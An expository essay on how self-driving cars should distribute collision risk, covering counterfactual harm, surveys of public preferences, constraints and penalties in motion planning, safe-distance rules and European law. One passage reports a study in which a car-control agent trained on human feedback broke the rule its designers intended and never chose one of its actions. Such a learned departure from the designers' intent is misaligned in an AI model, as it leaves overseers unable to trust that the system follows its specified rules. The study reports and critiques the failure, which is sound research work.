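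The duty of care allows some transfers of risk. D'Amato and colleagues express it as a minimum distance that the car must keep from each road user. This distance depends on speed and road conditions. If the lane is wide enough for the car to keep this distance from both A and B, several positions satisfy its duty to both. The car could then use the total-harm objective to choose among them, though it might have to stop short of x = 1.

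### Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

Hübner and White's rights-based reading, Lawlor's rule and the duty of care all treat hitting someone who would otherwise have been safe as worse than failing to save someone already in danger. The total-harm objective does not make this distinction, but *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) provides a way to measure the difference.

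They begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients recover, but doctors prefer the first treatment because it never kills a patient who would have lived. The second kills such patients, since half of the 20% it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

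Like Beckers and colleagues, they measure harm against a default, which here is what would have happened under some standard action, such as no treatment. If U is the person's well-being, then

harm = max(0, U under the default − U after the action)

benefit = max(0, U after the action − U under the default)

An action can have both an expected harm and an expected benefit, because it may turn out well or badly. The paper's first theorem states that

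expected U after the action − expected U under the default = expected benefit − expected harm

An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm in this sense. If one action has 0.1 more expected harm and 0.1 more expected benefit than another, the agent considers them equally good.

Richens and colleagues propose maximising U − λh instead, where h is the harm and λ measures how averse the agent is to causing it. At λ = 0 the agent is indifferent to harm, as before. If λ is positive, the agent accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for more than 1 + λ units of benefit.

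Their definition covers one person. To apply it to a car that could swerve into a bystander, we assume that harms and benefits to different people can be added up, and that the default is to brake without swerving. In Lawlor's truck case, the pedestrian would be safe under the default, so the whole 1% chance of death counts as harm. If we also assume that swerving removes the danger to the passengers, the benefit is 1.8 expected deaths avoided. The car swerves if 1.8 is greater than (1 + λ) × 0.01, which is true for any λ below 179.

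The same calculation gives a threshold for other cases. These figures are illustrative, and the default in the lane is the middle:

| Action | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Car takes the action if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, with a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian | 1.8 | 0.01 | 179 |
| Swerve, certainly killing one person to save five | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Move from the middle of the lane to x = 1 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.5 |

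A car with λ = 100 would swerve in the truck case but would not kill one person to save five. This seems closer to what many people think than the total-harm objective, which requires both actions, or Lawlor's rule, which forbids both. The car would also stay in the middle of the lane, because the benefit to B is only 1.5 times the harm to A.

Richens and colleagues use λ = 100 themselves when they apply their method to doses of a psychiatric drug. They find that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90% and the effect of treatment by only 2%, so most of the harm comes from the last small improvement. In the lane, every centimetre towards A has the same ratio of benefit to harm, so stopping slightly short of the edge would not avoid most of the harm for a small loss of benefit.

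Unlike the penalty, a larger weight wᵢ on pedestrians would count a pedestrian's death more heavily whether the car had swerved into a safe person or had failed to stop for someone who ran out in front of it. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on outcomes will cause needless harm in some circumstances, even if the agent can retrain for them.

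In the lane, a vehicle with λ above 0.5 always stays at its default position, so the choice of default determines who bears the risk. If the default is x = 1 rather than the middle, A bears all the risk, but none of it counts as harm because A would have borne it anyway. Braking without swerving is a plausible default in an emergency, because other road users expect it. But choosing a default requires a judgement about what people owe one another, which cannot be derived from the formula.

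### When the burden is a small change in risk

Most real decisions about lane position change people's risks very slightly. Suppose a car passing a cyclist moves over a little, which lowers the cyclist's chance of death from 10 to 7 in 10 million and raises an oncoming driver's from 1 to 2 in 10 million. Objections based on rights and duties have much less force here than they do against killing one person to save five. Lawlor allows a car to impose negligible risks but doesn't say how small a risk must be to count as negligible. D'Amato and colleagues would allow the move if the car kept its minimum distance from both the cyclist and the oncoming driver.

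But a carmaker's software makes the same decision many times. Over ten billion such passes, the move would save 3,000 cyclists and kill 1,000 drivers who would otherwise have lived. If nobody may impose a 1% risk of death without consent, it is strange that a company may adopt a policy it expects to kill a thousand people, as long as the risk in each pass is small enough. Limiting the risk per pass does not resolve this objection, so it makes more sense to ask how the whole policy changes each person's risk over a lifetime.

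Judged this way, everyone could accept the policy. The oncoming driver may also cycle on other days, and would then gain more from the policy than they lose. Rawls's objection would no longer apply to their expected harm, because the same person would bear the added risk and receive the larger benefit. This does not satisfy everyone, since people could say the same about the survival lottery. But the lottery is certain to kill a particular healthy person each time it is used, whereas the car's move leaves the driver almost as safe as before.

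### Whether the burden evens out over many trips

The burden evens out only if people change places often enough. Suppose someone is in A's position in a fraction q of encounters and in B's position in the rest. If vehicles always go to x = 1, their expected harm per encounter is 0.02q. If vehicles stay in the middle, it is 0.01q + 0.015(1 − q). The total-harm objective is better for them when q is below 0.6. Someone who is A and B equally often has 20% less expected harm than if vehicles stayed in the middle. But someone who is always A has twice as much expected harm per encounter, however many trips they take.

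In the lane example, the people who lose are those with better protection, such as car drivers, and some would consider this fair. But less protected people could easily lose instead. If a bus with thirty passengers is on one side and a lone cyclist is on the other, a vehicle that minimises total harm may well move towards the cyclist every time. Hölzer warns that a system designed to reduce total crashes could shift danger from vehicle occupants to more vulnerable road users, though he gives no measurements.

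The rule can also penalise people for protecting themselves. D'Amato and colleagues cite the philosopher Patrick Lin's point that a car minimising harm might aim for a cyclist with a helmet because that cyclist is more likely to survive. Suppose A and B are both cyclists without helmets, and each has an expected harm of 0.03 when the vehicle is as close to them as possible. The total expected harm is the same wherever the vehicle drives between them, so it can stay in the middle, where each has an expected harm of 0.015.

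If A puts on a helmet that reduces the 0.03 to 0.02, the vehicle moves all the way to A's side. Total expected harm falls from 0.030 to 0.020, but A's expected harm rises by a third, from 0.015 to 0.020. The same thing will happen whenever a vehicle has to pass between A and a cyclist without a helmet.

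## What do people want the vehicle to do?

Several of the moral arguments depend on what people would accept. Gogoll and Müller think rational people would choose to minimise total harm, Leben thinks they would protect the worst-off person, and Lawlor relies on most people's reactions to particular cases. Surveys can test some of these claims. Most surveys have offered only two options, but one let people put the car anywhere between two other road users, which is almost exactly the choice in the lane example.

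### A lane with 99 steps

Krügel and Uhl (2024) ran this survey online in Germany in December 2021 for *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. Each participant saw one picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and could move the car left or right in 99 steps to where they thought it should drive.

Krügel and Uhl told participants that a collision was very unlikely but possible, that the car could not hit both neighbours, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. The severity of a collision therefore depended only on how many people it involved. The chance of hitting a neighbour rose as the car got closer, and a red bar below each neighbour showed this chance. The overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle and grew exponentially towards either side.

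The 29 traffic situations differed in the number of people in the neighbouring cars (from one to five), in whether the neighbour on the right was a car or a cyclist, and in whether participants had to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car, which was otherwise empty. When both neighbours were cars, Krügel and Uhl also varied whether the fuller car was on the left or the right.

People had to answer two control questions correctly to take part, and 1,807 of 4,104 did so, according to a draft of the article with the same title, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022). The survey company matched the participants to the German population by age, gender and federal state, but people who understood the task may still differ from the majority who did not.

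When each neighbouring car held one person, participants on average put the empty car almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers were unequal, they put it slightly closer to the car with fewer people. In the draft, each one-unit increase in the passenger ratio (the number of people in the fuller car divided by the number in the other) added 2.33 steps to the distance from the fuller car. Going from 1:1 to 5:1 raises the ratio by 4, which implies a shift of about 9 steps out of 99.

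The published article has slightly different figures because it uses a simpler calculation, and fewer situations for the empty car. The last column is arithmetic from its slopes:

| Situation | Steps per unit of ratio, 2022 draft | Steps per unit of ratio, 2024 article | Shift from 1:1 to 5:1, 2024 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car empty | 2.33 | 2.17 | 8.7 steps |
| Participant inside the self-driving car | 2.03 | 1.62 | 6.5 steps |
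| Cyclist on the right, self-driving car empty | 1.77 | 1.78 | 7.1 steps |

Participants who imagined themselves in the car still moved it away from the middle, even though this raised their chance of dying. Their slope did not differ significantly from the slope for the empty car. To check that people understood this risk, Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back and asked where a passenger in the self-driving car would be safest. The 51 who answered by moving the car put it in the middle on average, and 92% of all 108 chose the middle when asked in words.

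Participants gave the cyclist slightly more room than a car driver when there was one person on each side, though the difference could be due to chance. As the number of people in the car on the left rose, participants moved the self-driving car towards the cyclist. Cyclists usually get more room because they are easier to injure, but the survey removed that reason by making a collision as likely to kill a car's occupants as a cyclist.

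Some other influences had little to do with ethics. In the draft, participants with an empty car kept about 3.6 steps less distance from the fuller car when that car was on the right. This effect is more than a third as large as the whole shift from 1:1 to 5:1. Krügel and Uhl suggest it may reflect the German rule that drivers in a traffic jam must leave an emergency lane to the right of the far-left lane.

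### What a nine-step shift means

Participants kept the car far from the edge, but they may still accept the total-harm objective. The survey's collision probabilities rose exponentially, so the position that minimised expected deaths may have been near the middle. In the exponential lane model, minimising expected deaths produces a nine-step shift at 5:1 if k is about 9. Krügel and Uhl do not report the steepness of their curve, so the published figures cannot show whether participants moved the car too little, too much or just enough to minimise expected deaths.

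The passenger situation fits the same model fairly well. With a passenger in the self-driving car, a collision kills six people on one side or two on the other, so the ratio is 3:1 instead of 5:1. At k = 9, the shift should fall from about 9 steps to 6, and in the 2024 article it falls from 8.7 to 6.5. This support is weak because the drop is smaller in the draft, from 9.3 to 8.1, and the difference between the situations could be due to chance.

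The survey therefore does not test the original lane example, where the harms are linear and minimising total harm sends the vehicle all the way to A. A survey could test whether people would accept that by showing them red bars that each grow or shrink by a constant amount with every step.

An average near the middle can also hide people who chose an extreme. Krügel and Uhl publish averages and standard errors for each situation, but not the distribution of individual answers, although they offer the data on request. Their statistics for the empty car imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 19 steps around the trend line, which is twice the shift itself. (This is a calculation from the log-likelihood in the article, a measure of how well the line fits, and not a published finding.)

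At 5:1, the trend line puts the average at step 61. Suppose one participant in five pushed the car up against the single occupant, at step 99, and the other four left it at about 52. The average would be 61 and the standard deviation 19, the same as in the survey. A bell curve of moderate answers centred on 61 could also produce these figures. The spread would have been much larger if nearly everybody had chosen one edge or the other. Most people therefore did not choose the edges, but a sizeable minority could have.

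A later study makes it less likely that most people simply stayed in the middle. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how to distribute traffic risks. They report that the "vast majority" in every country chose not to minimise the chance of an accident and took its severity into account too. Preferences were very similar across the countries, and participants in none of them gave cyclists more room than their vulnerability would justify. This does not show that most individuals are moderate, because someone who goes to the edge also does not minimise the chance of an accident.

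### Surveys with only two options

Earlier surveys could not reveal a preference for a middle position because they did not offer one. The best-known are six online surveys of US residents, run between June and November 2015 and reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016). They described cars that had to kill either pedestrians or their own passenger, and the outcome of each choice was certain.

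In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of people saved.

Participants were much less keen to own such a car. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying one that would sacrifice them and a family member to minimise casualties was 19, compared with 50 for a car that put its passengers first. They also disliked the idea of making casualty-minimising cars compulsory. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

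Bonnefon and colleagues described a social dilemma in which people wanted others to have cars that minimised casualties but wanted to ride in cars that protected their passengers. They warned that regulation could lead to more deaths if it delayed the adoption of safer cars. They also noted that the public debate was just beginning and that these attitudes might change.

Krügel and Uhl report that the dilemma disappeared in all eight countries when people assessed everyday risks instead of certain deaths. To explain this, they suggest in the German article that someone may be more willing to rescue a child from a burning building if they have a chance of surviving themselves.

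But part of the contrast may come from differences in the questions. The German survey asked where the car should drive, not whether participants would buy it. In 2015, participants also approved of sacrificing themselves when asked about morality, and were reluctant only when asked about buying. A proper test would ask whether people would pay for a car that drove slightly closer to danger for the sake of others. Krügel and Uhl propose a version in which participants would lose real money whenever "their" car crashed.

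Krügel's (2024) doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, which has the same title as the article, summarises three other studies that added risk to two-option cases, with 1,011 people in the United States. In the standard trolley case, 92% would divert the trolley towards one person to save five. Giving the five a 1% chance of escaping made almost no difference. Even when the five had only a 20% chance of being killed, almost half (49%) would still divert it.

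At a 20% risk to the five, the expected number of deaths is one whichever way the trolley goes (5 × 0.2 = 1), and the participants split almost evenly. At any higher risk, diverting the trolley leads to fewer expected deaths. If everyone had chosen to minimise total harm, support for diverting would have stayed high until the risk fell to 20%. Instead it declined gradually, so some participants gave extra weight to the chance that nobody would die, or had some other reason not to divert the trolley.

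Each participant saw one case and picked one of two options, so the gradual decline came entirely from changes in the proportion of people choosing each option. In the German survey, too, a gradual change in the average position could have come partly from more people choosing an extreme.

In the third study, an empty self-driving car approached a narrow stretch of road with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The chance of hitting the single worker was 1%, and the chance of hitting the five ranged from 1% down to 0.2%. The answers were nearly the same as for the trolley, so very small probabilities do not seem to change how people weigh the number of people at risk against the chance of hitting them.

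People may be less willing to have the car swerve in an emergency. The review *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023) describes a survey in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, even when another action would have been better for overall well-being. Participants disliked the car steering towards somebody else, but their preference is compatible with extreme braking.

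### An agent trained on human feedback

Engineers can let software learn a rule from people's judgements instead of asking people to state one. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried this with 200 written collision scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. They encoded each scenario as 40 numbers, such as the car's speed, its number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The software could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. It could not brake, because the researchers assumed that braking would not be enough.

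Two college students with no training in ethics compared pairs of possible manoeuvres and said which was more ethically appropriate. A second model learned to predict their preferences. Its predictions made up 70% of the score the agent tried to maximise, and a fixed safety score made up the other 30%.

Mbrice and colleagues measured accuracy against a written set of rules, not against the students' preferences. Under the utilitarian framework, the correct action was the one that hit the fewest pedestrians, and the agent chose it in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When they trained the agent directly on the fixed score, without human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%.

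They report that the agent trained on feedback chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios, and that the students had tended to reward that choice. They conclude that the agent learned how people practise ethics rather than how philosophers define it.

There are good reasons to doubt this conclusion. The agent never swerved left, although that was the correct action in 100 of the 200 scenarios. Always swerving left would have been right half the time, which is better than 42.5%. A taste for self-sacrifice, or a reluctance to cause harm by acting, does not easily explain why the agent swerved right but never left. Mbrice and colleagues also found that the model of the students' preferences had overfitted, learning noise in their answers as well as any real pattern.

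The definition of accuracy also makes self-sacrifice harder to interpret. The rule counts pedestrians but not the people in the car, so a swerve that killed the passengers to save pedestrians would count as correct. Self-sacrifice could lower accuracy only if the car also hit more pedestrians than necessary. The study used two raters, so it is evidence about those two people, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge. It does show that training on human preferences can produce an agent that breaks the rule its designers intended, but it doesn't show whether the preferences or the training were at fault.

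### Experts on everyday driving

Most driving involves much smaller conflicts, such as how to pass a cyclist. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The experts watched a video in which an automated car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. The passenger has an important meeting. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and there is no safe passing zone in sight.

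The experts consistently put safety first, but were flexible about the traffic rule and also considered efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Suryana and colleagues used these answers to derive a framework that lets the car depart from a rule to a limited extent when there is a good enough reason.

This supports moderate manoeuvres only indirectly. The total-harm objective leaves out comfort and public acceptance, which are both reasons to avoid hard braking and sharp steering. But the experts were discussing a situation with time to think and an empty lane beside the car, so it is unclear whether they would want a gentler manoeuvre if it made someone more likely to be hurt.

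### From survey answers to what is right

Survey answers can test the parts of a moral argument that are claims about what people think or would choose. For example, Leben's rule would keep the car in the middle in the German survey however many people were on each side, because moving away from the middle always gives somebody a higher individual risk. On average, participants moved the car away from the middle, even when they were not in it and had no personal stake. This is some evidence against the claim that impartial people would choose Leben's rule. It is not decisive, because Leben imagines people who do not know which position they will occupy, and the survey did not ask participants to reason this way.

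Krügel and Uhl want to give public opinion a larger role. They argue that imposing a risk may be justified if the people affected have agreed to it, and that software trained on the judgements of a representative sample could count as a form of collective agreement. People would give these judgements in advance, when they are calmer and more impartial than a driver in an emergency. Paulo and Möck (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, also see a role for evidence about public preferences in regulating self-driving cars.

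Krügel summarises several objections that philosophers have raised to relying on surveys. Questions of life and death should not depend on gut reactions to artificial stories. A survey collects preferences, whereas ethics also needs arguments for and against each option. Preferences can be racist or otherwise unjust, however many people share them. And most participants have little experience of self-driving cars, so their views may change once they have more.

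Another problem with the appeal to agreement is that people can disagree with the average answer. If the average at 5:1 is step 61, a participant who wanted the car in the middle has not consented to step 61, and neither has the driver alone in the car on the other side. A vote could give the rule democratic authority, as it does for speed limits that many drivers dislike. But the five people in the fuller car would always outvote that driver, so the vote could not settle whether the extra risk was fair.

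## What changes when some actions are forbidden?

A majority could always vote to put the extra risk on a driver who is alone in a car. A side constraint would protect that driver, however much the others stood to gain. The moral case for side constraints is based on rights and duties, but their effect on extreme control choices depends on how the software applies them.

### Duties as limits on motion

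Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that optimal control has two places for an ethical principle. A designer can make it a cost, which the vehicle weighs against other costs, or a constraint, which rules some motions out. The vehicle then chooses the control u with the lowest cost J(u), subject to

gⱼ(u) ≤ 0 for every rule j

where gⱼ(u) is positive if u would break rule j, and grows with the size of the breach. For a rule against leaving the lane, it could be the distance by which the car would cross the line. Controls that break any rule drop out, however low their cost.

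Gerdes and Thornton compare costs to consequentialism, and constraints to deontological ethics, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. In their examples, preferences such as smooth steering and keeping to the centre of the lane are costs, while the duty not to hit anyone is a constraint. Physical limits are also constraints, so a duty shrinks the feasible set as rain or a wall does.

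The same duty can require gentle control, extreme control or the impossible, depending on the situation. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, can brake at up to 8 m/s², and must stop before it reaches a pedestrian. If the pedestrian is 20 metres away, any steady rate from 5.6 to 8 m/s² satisfies the duty, and a car designed to prefer comfort would brake at 5.6. At 14.1 metres, the car must brake fully. At 12 metres, as in the earlier braking example, it cannot stop in time. Gerdes and Thornton accept that the duty may require extreme control, because they think a vehicle should avoid a collision however abruptly it has to steer.

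### The lane example with a cap

In the two-person lane example, suppose the vehicle may not impose an expected harm above some cap c on anybody. A's harm is 0.02x, so x can be at most c/0.02. B's is 0.03(1 − x), so x must be at least 1 − c/0.03. Within those limits, the vehicle still minimises the total. The figures are again illustrative:

| Cap on each person's expected harm | Positions allowed | Position chosen | Harm to A | Harm to B | Total |
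|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.33 to 1 | 1 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| 0.015 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.015 | 0.0075 | 0.0225 |
| 0.012 | 0.6 only | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.0240 |
| 0.010 | none | none | – | – | – |

With a cap of 0.015, the vehicle goes as far towards A as the cap allows, so A bears the maximum permitted harm. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, see this as a general weakness of turning a value into a constraint. If a city requires a developer to include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats, the most profitable building will probably contain exactly that number. A constraint doesn't rank the options it permits, so the choice among them depends on the objective, which usually favours an option at the limit.

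The cap therefore doesn't make the vehicle moderate. The vehicle is well inside the lane, at 0.75, only because the designer chose 0.015. The cap also makes the steering shorter, not gentler. In the metre-wide version of the lane, the vehicle would steer fully towards A for 0.25 seconds and then fully the other way for 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds each way without the cap.

A cap on expected harm has no effect if the vehicle would have stayed within it anyway. In the convex lane, with k = 10, one person on A's side and five on B's, the vehicle goes to 0.58 and the person on A's side has an expected harm of 0.015, so a cap of 0.02 would not change its choice. Laufer and colleagues call such a constraint trivial.

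In the original lane, protecting A also has a price. Between caps of 0.012 and 0.020, the lowest possible total is

H = 0.03 − 0.5c

so lowering the cap by 0.001 adds 0.0005 to the total. Economists call this rate of 0.5 the cap's shadow price. It is the difference between the 0.001 that A gains and the 0.0015 that B loses. At the tightest cap the vehicle can meet, 0.012, it ends up at 0.6, which is also where Leben's rule of protecting the worst-off person puts it.

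Driving right up to a limit is risky when the vehicle must estimate the limit. If the estimate of A's harm is as likely to be too high as too low, a vehicle at 0.75 exceeds A's cap half the time. The braking example has the same problem, since a car that brakes at exactly 5.6 m/s² stops with no room to spare.

A designer can add a safety margin, but this makes the limits harder to satisfy together. Suppose the true coefficients for A and B are normally distributed around 0.02 and 0.03, each with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean. To be 95% sure of meeting each cap of 0.015, the vehicle has to stay between 0.57 and 0.64, whereas without a margin it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. At 99.9%, no position satisfies both caps.

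### When no action meets every limit

With a cap of 0.010, A's limit requires x to be at most 0.5 and B's requires it to be at least 0.67. No value of x meets both limits, but the software still has to set the steering and brakes. Gerdes and Thornton equate dilemmas with infeasible mathematical problems like this one, and note that each added constraint makes such problems more likely.

Being unable to meet the cap can be a good reason to look for an option outside the original problem, such as slowing down, or waiting behind A and B instead of passing between them. The hard cases are those where it is too late to do either. Suppose slowing down reduces both people's expected harm by the same proportion. A reduction of one sixth would bring both figures to 0.010 at x = 0.6. If harm grows with the square of speed, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h would only have to slow to about 46 km/h to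 achieve this.

One solution is to rank the rules. Gerdes and Thornton suggest three, in the style of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A vehicle should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not collide with another vehicle unless that is the only way to avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. And it should not hit any other object unless avoiding it would break one of the first two rules.

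To apply this ranking, a vehicle only has to recognise what kind of object is in front of it. It does not have to predict injuries, and Gerdes and Thornton doubt that it could do so reliably. They admit that the ranking could give a worse result than a calculation of harm, such as serious property damage to avoid slightly injuring a pedestrian, but they think society might accept this in return for clear rules that put human life first.

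A strict ranking of rules is harder to accept when both sides are people. It would make a car hit another car at high speed, endangering four passengers, to avoid brushing against a cyclist at walking pace. Ranking itself produces extreme choices, because the smallest gain under a higher rule outweighs any loss under a lower one. It also provides no way to choose when the car must hit either one pedestrian or five, because both options break the same rule.

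Another solution is to let the vehicle exceed a limit at a price. The amount by which it exceeds the limit is a slack variable, z. In the lane, the vehicle would minimise

H(x) + M(z_A + z_B)

where z_A and z_B are the amounts by which A's and B's harms exceed the cap, and M is the penalty for each unit of excess. Gerdes and Thornton recommend this method, with larger penalties for more important rules. They intend each constraint to hold normally and to give way to a very high cost only in a dilemma.

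With a cap of 0.010 and no chance to slow down, the different ways out of the conflict lead to quite different positions:

| Way out | Position | Harm to A | Harm to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the cap and minimise the total | 1 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| Put B's cap first, then come as close to A's as possible | 0.67 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0233 |
| Put A's cap first, then come as close to B's as possible | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.0250 |
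| Penalise the sum of the excesses (M above 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0233 |
| Penalise the sum of the squared excesses (very large M) | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.0238 |

Penalising the sum of the excesses keeps B at the cap and gives all the excess to A, because B's harm changes faster with position. Penalising the sum of their squares divides the excess more evenly. A designer who chooses between these penalties is therefore deciding how A and B share the risk.

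### Penalties bring the trade-off back

A finite penalty can also fail to enforce a cap that the vehicle could have met. With a cap of 0.015, moving 0.1 beyond x = 0.75 lowers the total harm by 0.001 and adds 0.002M in penalties. The vehicle stays at 0.75 if M is above 0.5, the shadow price. If M is below 0.5, the vehicle moves to x = 1, as if there were no cap.

If B's side has ten people, each with B's expected harm, moving 0.1 towards A lowers the total by 0.028, so the vehicle breaks A's cap unless M is above 14. A penalty of 10 would protect A when one person is on B's side but not when ten are. A side constraint is supposed to prevent this kind of trade, which happens here even though every position from 0.5 to 0.75 respects everyone's cap. A finite penalty works as a constraint only if it outweighs anything the vehicle could gain by breaking the rule.

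Designers cannot make M too large. Gerdes and Thornton warn that when some costs are many times larger than others, the calculation can become unstable and produce rapidly changing controls or extreme actions. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite penalty for unbelief makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. Suppose M is a million in the metre-wide lane. Once the vehicle is at A's limit, a one-centimetre error in A's estimated position changes the penalty by 200, about ten thousand times the total expected harm, so tiny sensor errors would determine how the vehicle steers.

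Software can avoid this by solving the problem in stages. It first checks whether any control satisfies every rule, and considers breaches only if none does. Benefits to the ten people could not then justify exceeding A's cap as long as some position satisfied everyone's cap. But designers would still have to decide how to compare breaches when every control breaks a rule.

### A risk limit in a working planner

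The planner built by Geisslinger and colleagues generates many possible paths, calculates the risk each path poses to every road user, and sorts the paths into four levels of validity. It then picks the path with the lowest cost from the highest level that contains any. One requirement for the top level is that the path's risk stays below a "maximum acceptable risk". In their illustration, overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed this limit, so the car stays behind them even though overtaking would be quicker.

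The limit applies to the highest risk at any moment of the path, not to the risk added up over time. A path that keeps a cyclist's risk just under the limit for five seconds therefore passes the same test as one that does so for an instant. For the automated vehicle itself, the planner combines the risks from possible collisions with different road users. If three road users each pose a risk of 0.01 to the vehicle, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03. The planner does not combine risks this way for other people, because it has less information about the dangers they face.

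When no path meets the limit, the planner falls back on its risk term alone, so its controls can become harsher and there is no fixed ceiling on one person's risk. In the lane example, a planner that used only total risk, with a cap of 0.010, would drive to x = 1 and expose A to twice the cap. The cap would not prevent this, but the planner also weighs how people share the risk, which may prevent it.

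Geisslinger and colleagues think society should decide the maximum acceptable risk, and they do not set a value for it. They think the safety of today's human drivers gives a first indication. They also note that authorities already set such limits indirectly, through speed limits and rules on safe distances.

### Safe distances

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, expresses safe-distance rules mathematically. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017. Geisslinger and colleagues cite it as guaranteeing that an automated vehicle will not be responsible for any accident.

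When one car follows another, RSS requires a gap of at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula covers a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at rate B, while the rear car keeps accelerating at rate a during its response time ρ. The rear car then brakes at rate b. The first three terms are the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels.

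Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If the rear car counts on braking at 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 40 metres. If it counts on 8 m/s², it needs 13 metres. The rear car can therefore keep a long gap and brake gently, or keep a short gap and possibly need all its braking force. A limit that applies before an emergency can thus make an extreme choice unnecessary during it, which a cap on harm during the emergency cannot do.

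This protection depends on other drivers too. In the earlier example with three cars in a line, the rear car was 10 metres behind the middle one. The middle car could have braked fully without being hit if the gap had been 17.2 metres, but it cannot control that gap. RSS makes the rear car responsible for the gap, as Lawlor does. The total-harm objective would still make the middle car brake more gently.

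RSS also requires a vehicle to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another one. This rule is similar to the principle that D'Amato and colleagues derive from the duty of care, and neither depends on how severe the two crashes would be.

### Are traffic rules limits or costs?

Gerdes and Thornton think traffic law works better as a set of costs than as a set of constraints. Human drivers often exceed the speed limit slightly, roll through stop signs, and cross double yellow lines to pass parked vehicles. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way junctions because they waited for other cars to stop completely.

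In one simulation, a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder comes up behind an obstacle blocking its lane. If the lines on both sides of the lane are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, blocking the traffic behind it. If crossing a line is only penalised, the car can go round on the left or use the shoulder, whichever carries the lower penalty. Not hitting anyone remains a hard constraint, so the car enters the opposite lane only when no traffic is coming.

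Treating traffic rules as factors to be weighed can go too far. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a US recall of a system programmed to let cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. It argues that such a system would probably still count as an unreasonable risk even if a study showed that it prevented rear-end collisions and improved safety overall. A company that programs this behaviour breaks the law at every junction its cars use, while a human driver who rolls through a stop sign makes a decision about only one. The blocked lane is a better case for an exception, because the car has no lawful way to continue and can detect that the way round is clear.

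### What laws and standards forbid

Lawmakers' rules for dilemmas are much less detailed than a planner needs. They are clearest about personal characteristics. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded that vehicles must not choose victims by features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving contains a similar ban for cases where risk to human life is unavoidable.

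The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted, its technical requirements barred vehicles from weighting people by personal characteristics or putting the lives of people inside the vehicle above the lives of those outside. An EU amendment of March 2026 added requirements for automated valet parking, but approval of the driving system still depends on the technical annex.

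A ban on using personal characteristics limits the information the vehicle may use to calculate harm but not its motion, so the ban can never leave the vehicle without a permitted action. But it can raise total harm, because some of these characteristics, such as age, affect how badly people are hurt. The AAA Foundation estimated that a 70-year-old pedestrian hit at 25 mph faces about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph.

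In the lane example, suppose B is more vulnerable than A only because B is older. The ban would require the vehicle to estimate the two harms as equal, so the estimated total would be the same at every position. The vehicle could then stay in the middle, where the true total is 0.025, instead of driving to x = 1, where it is 0.020. Here the ban does make the choice more moderate, because it removes the vehicle's reason to prefer one side. If B is more vulnerable because B is on a bicycle, the ban probably doesn't apply, since the type of road user is not a personal characteristic in the usual sense. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the difference is due to a helmet.

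The laws give less guidance on how the number of victims should count. The German commission rejected offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These positions are compatible if the programming lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be hurt. The lane example meets that condition only for people who change places often enough. The 2021 law gives human life priority over other interests, such as property, but does not specify whether a vehicle may endanger one person to save several.

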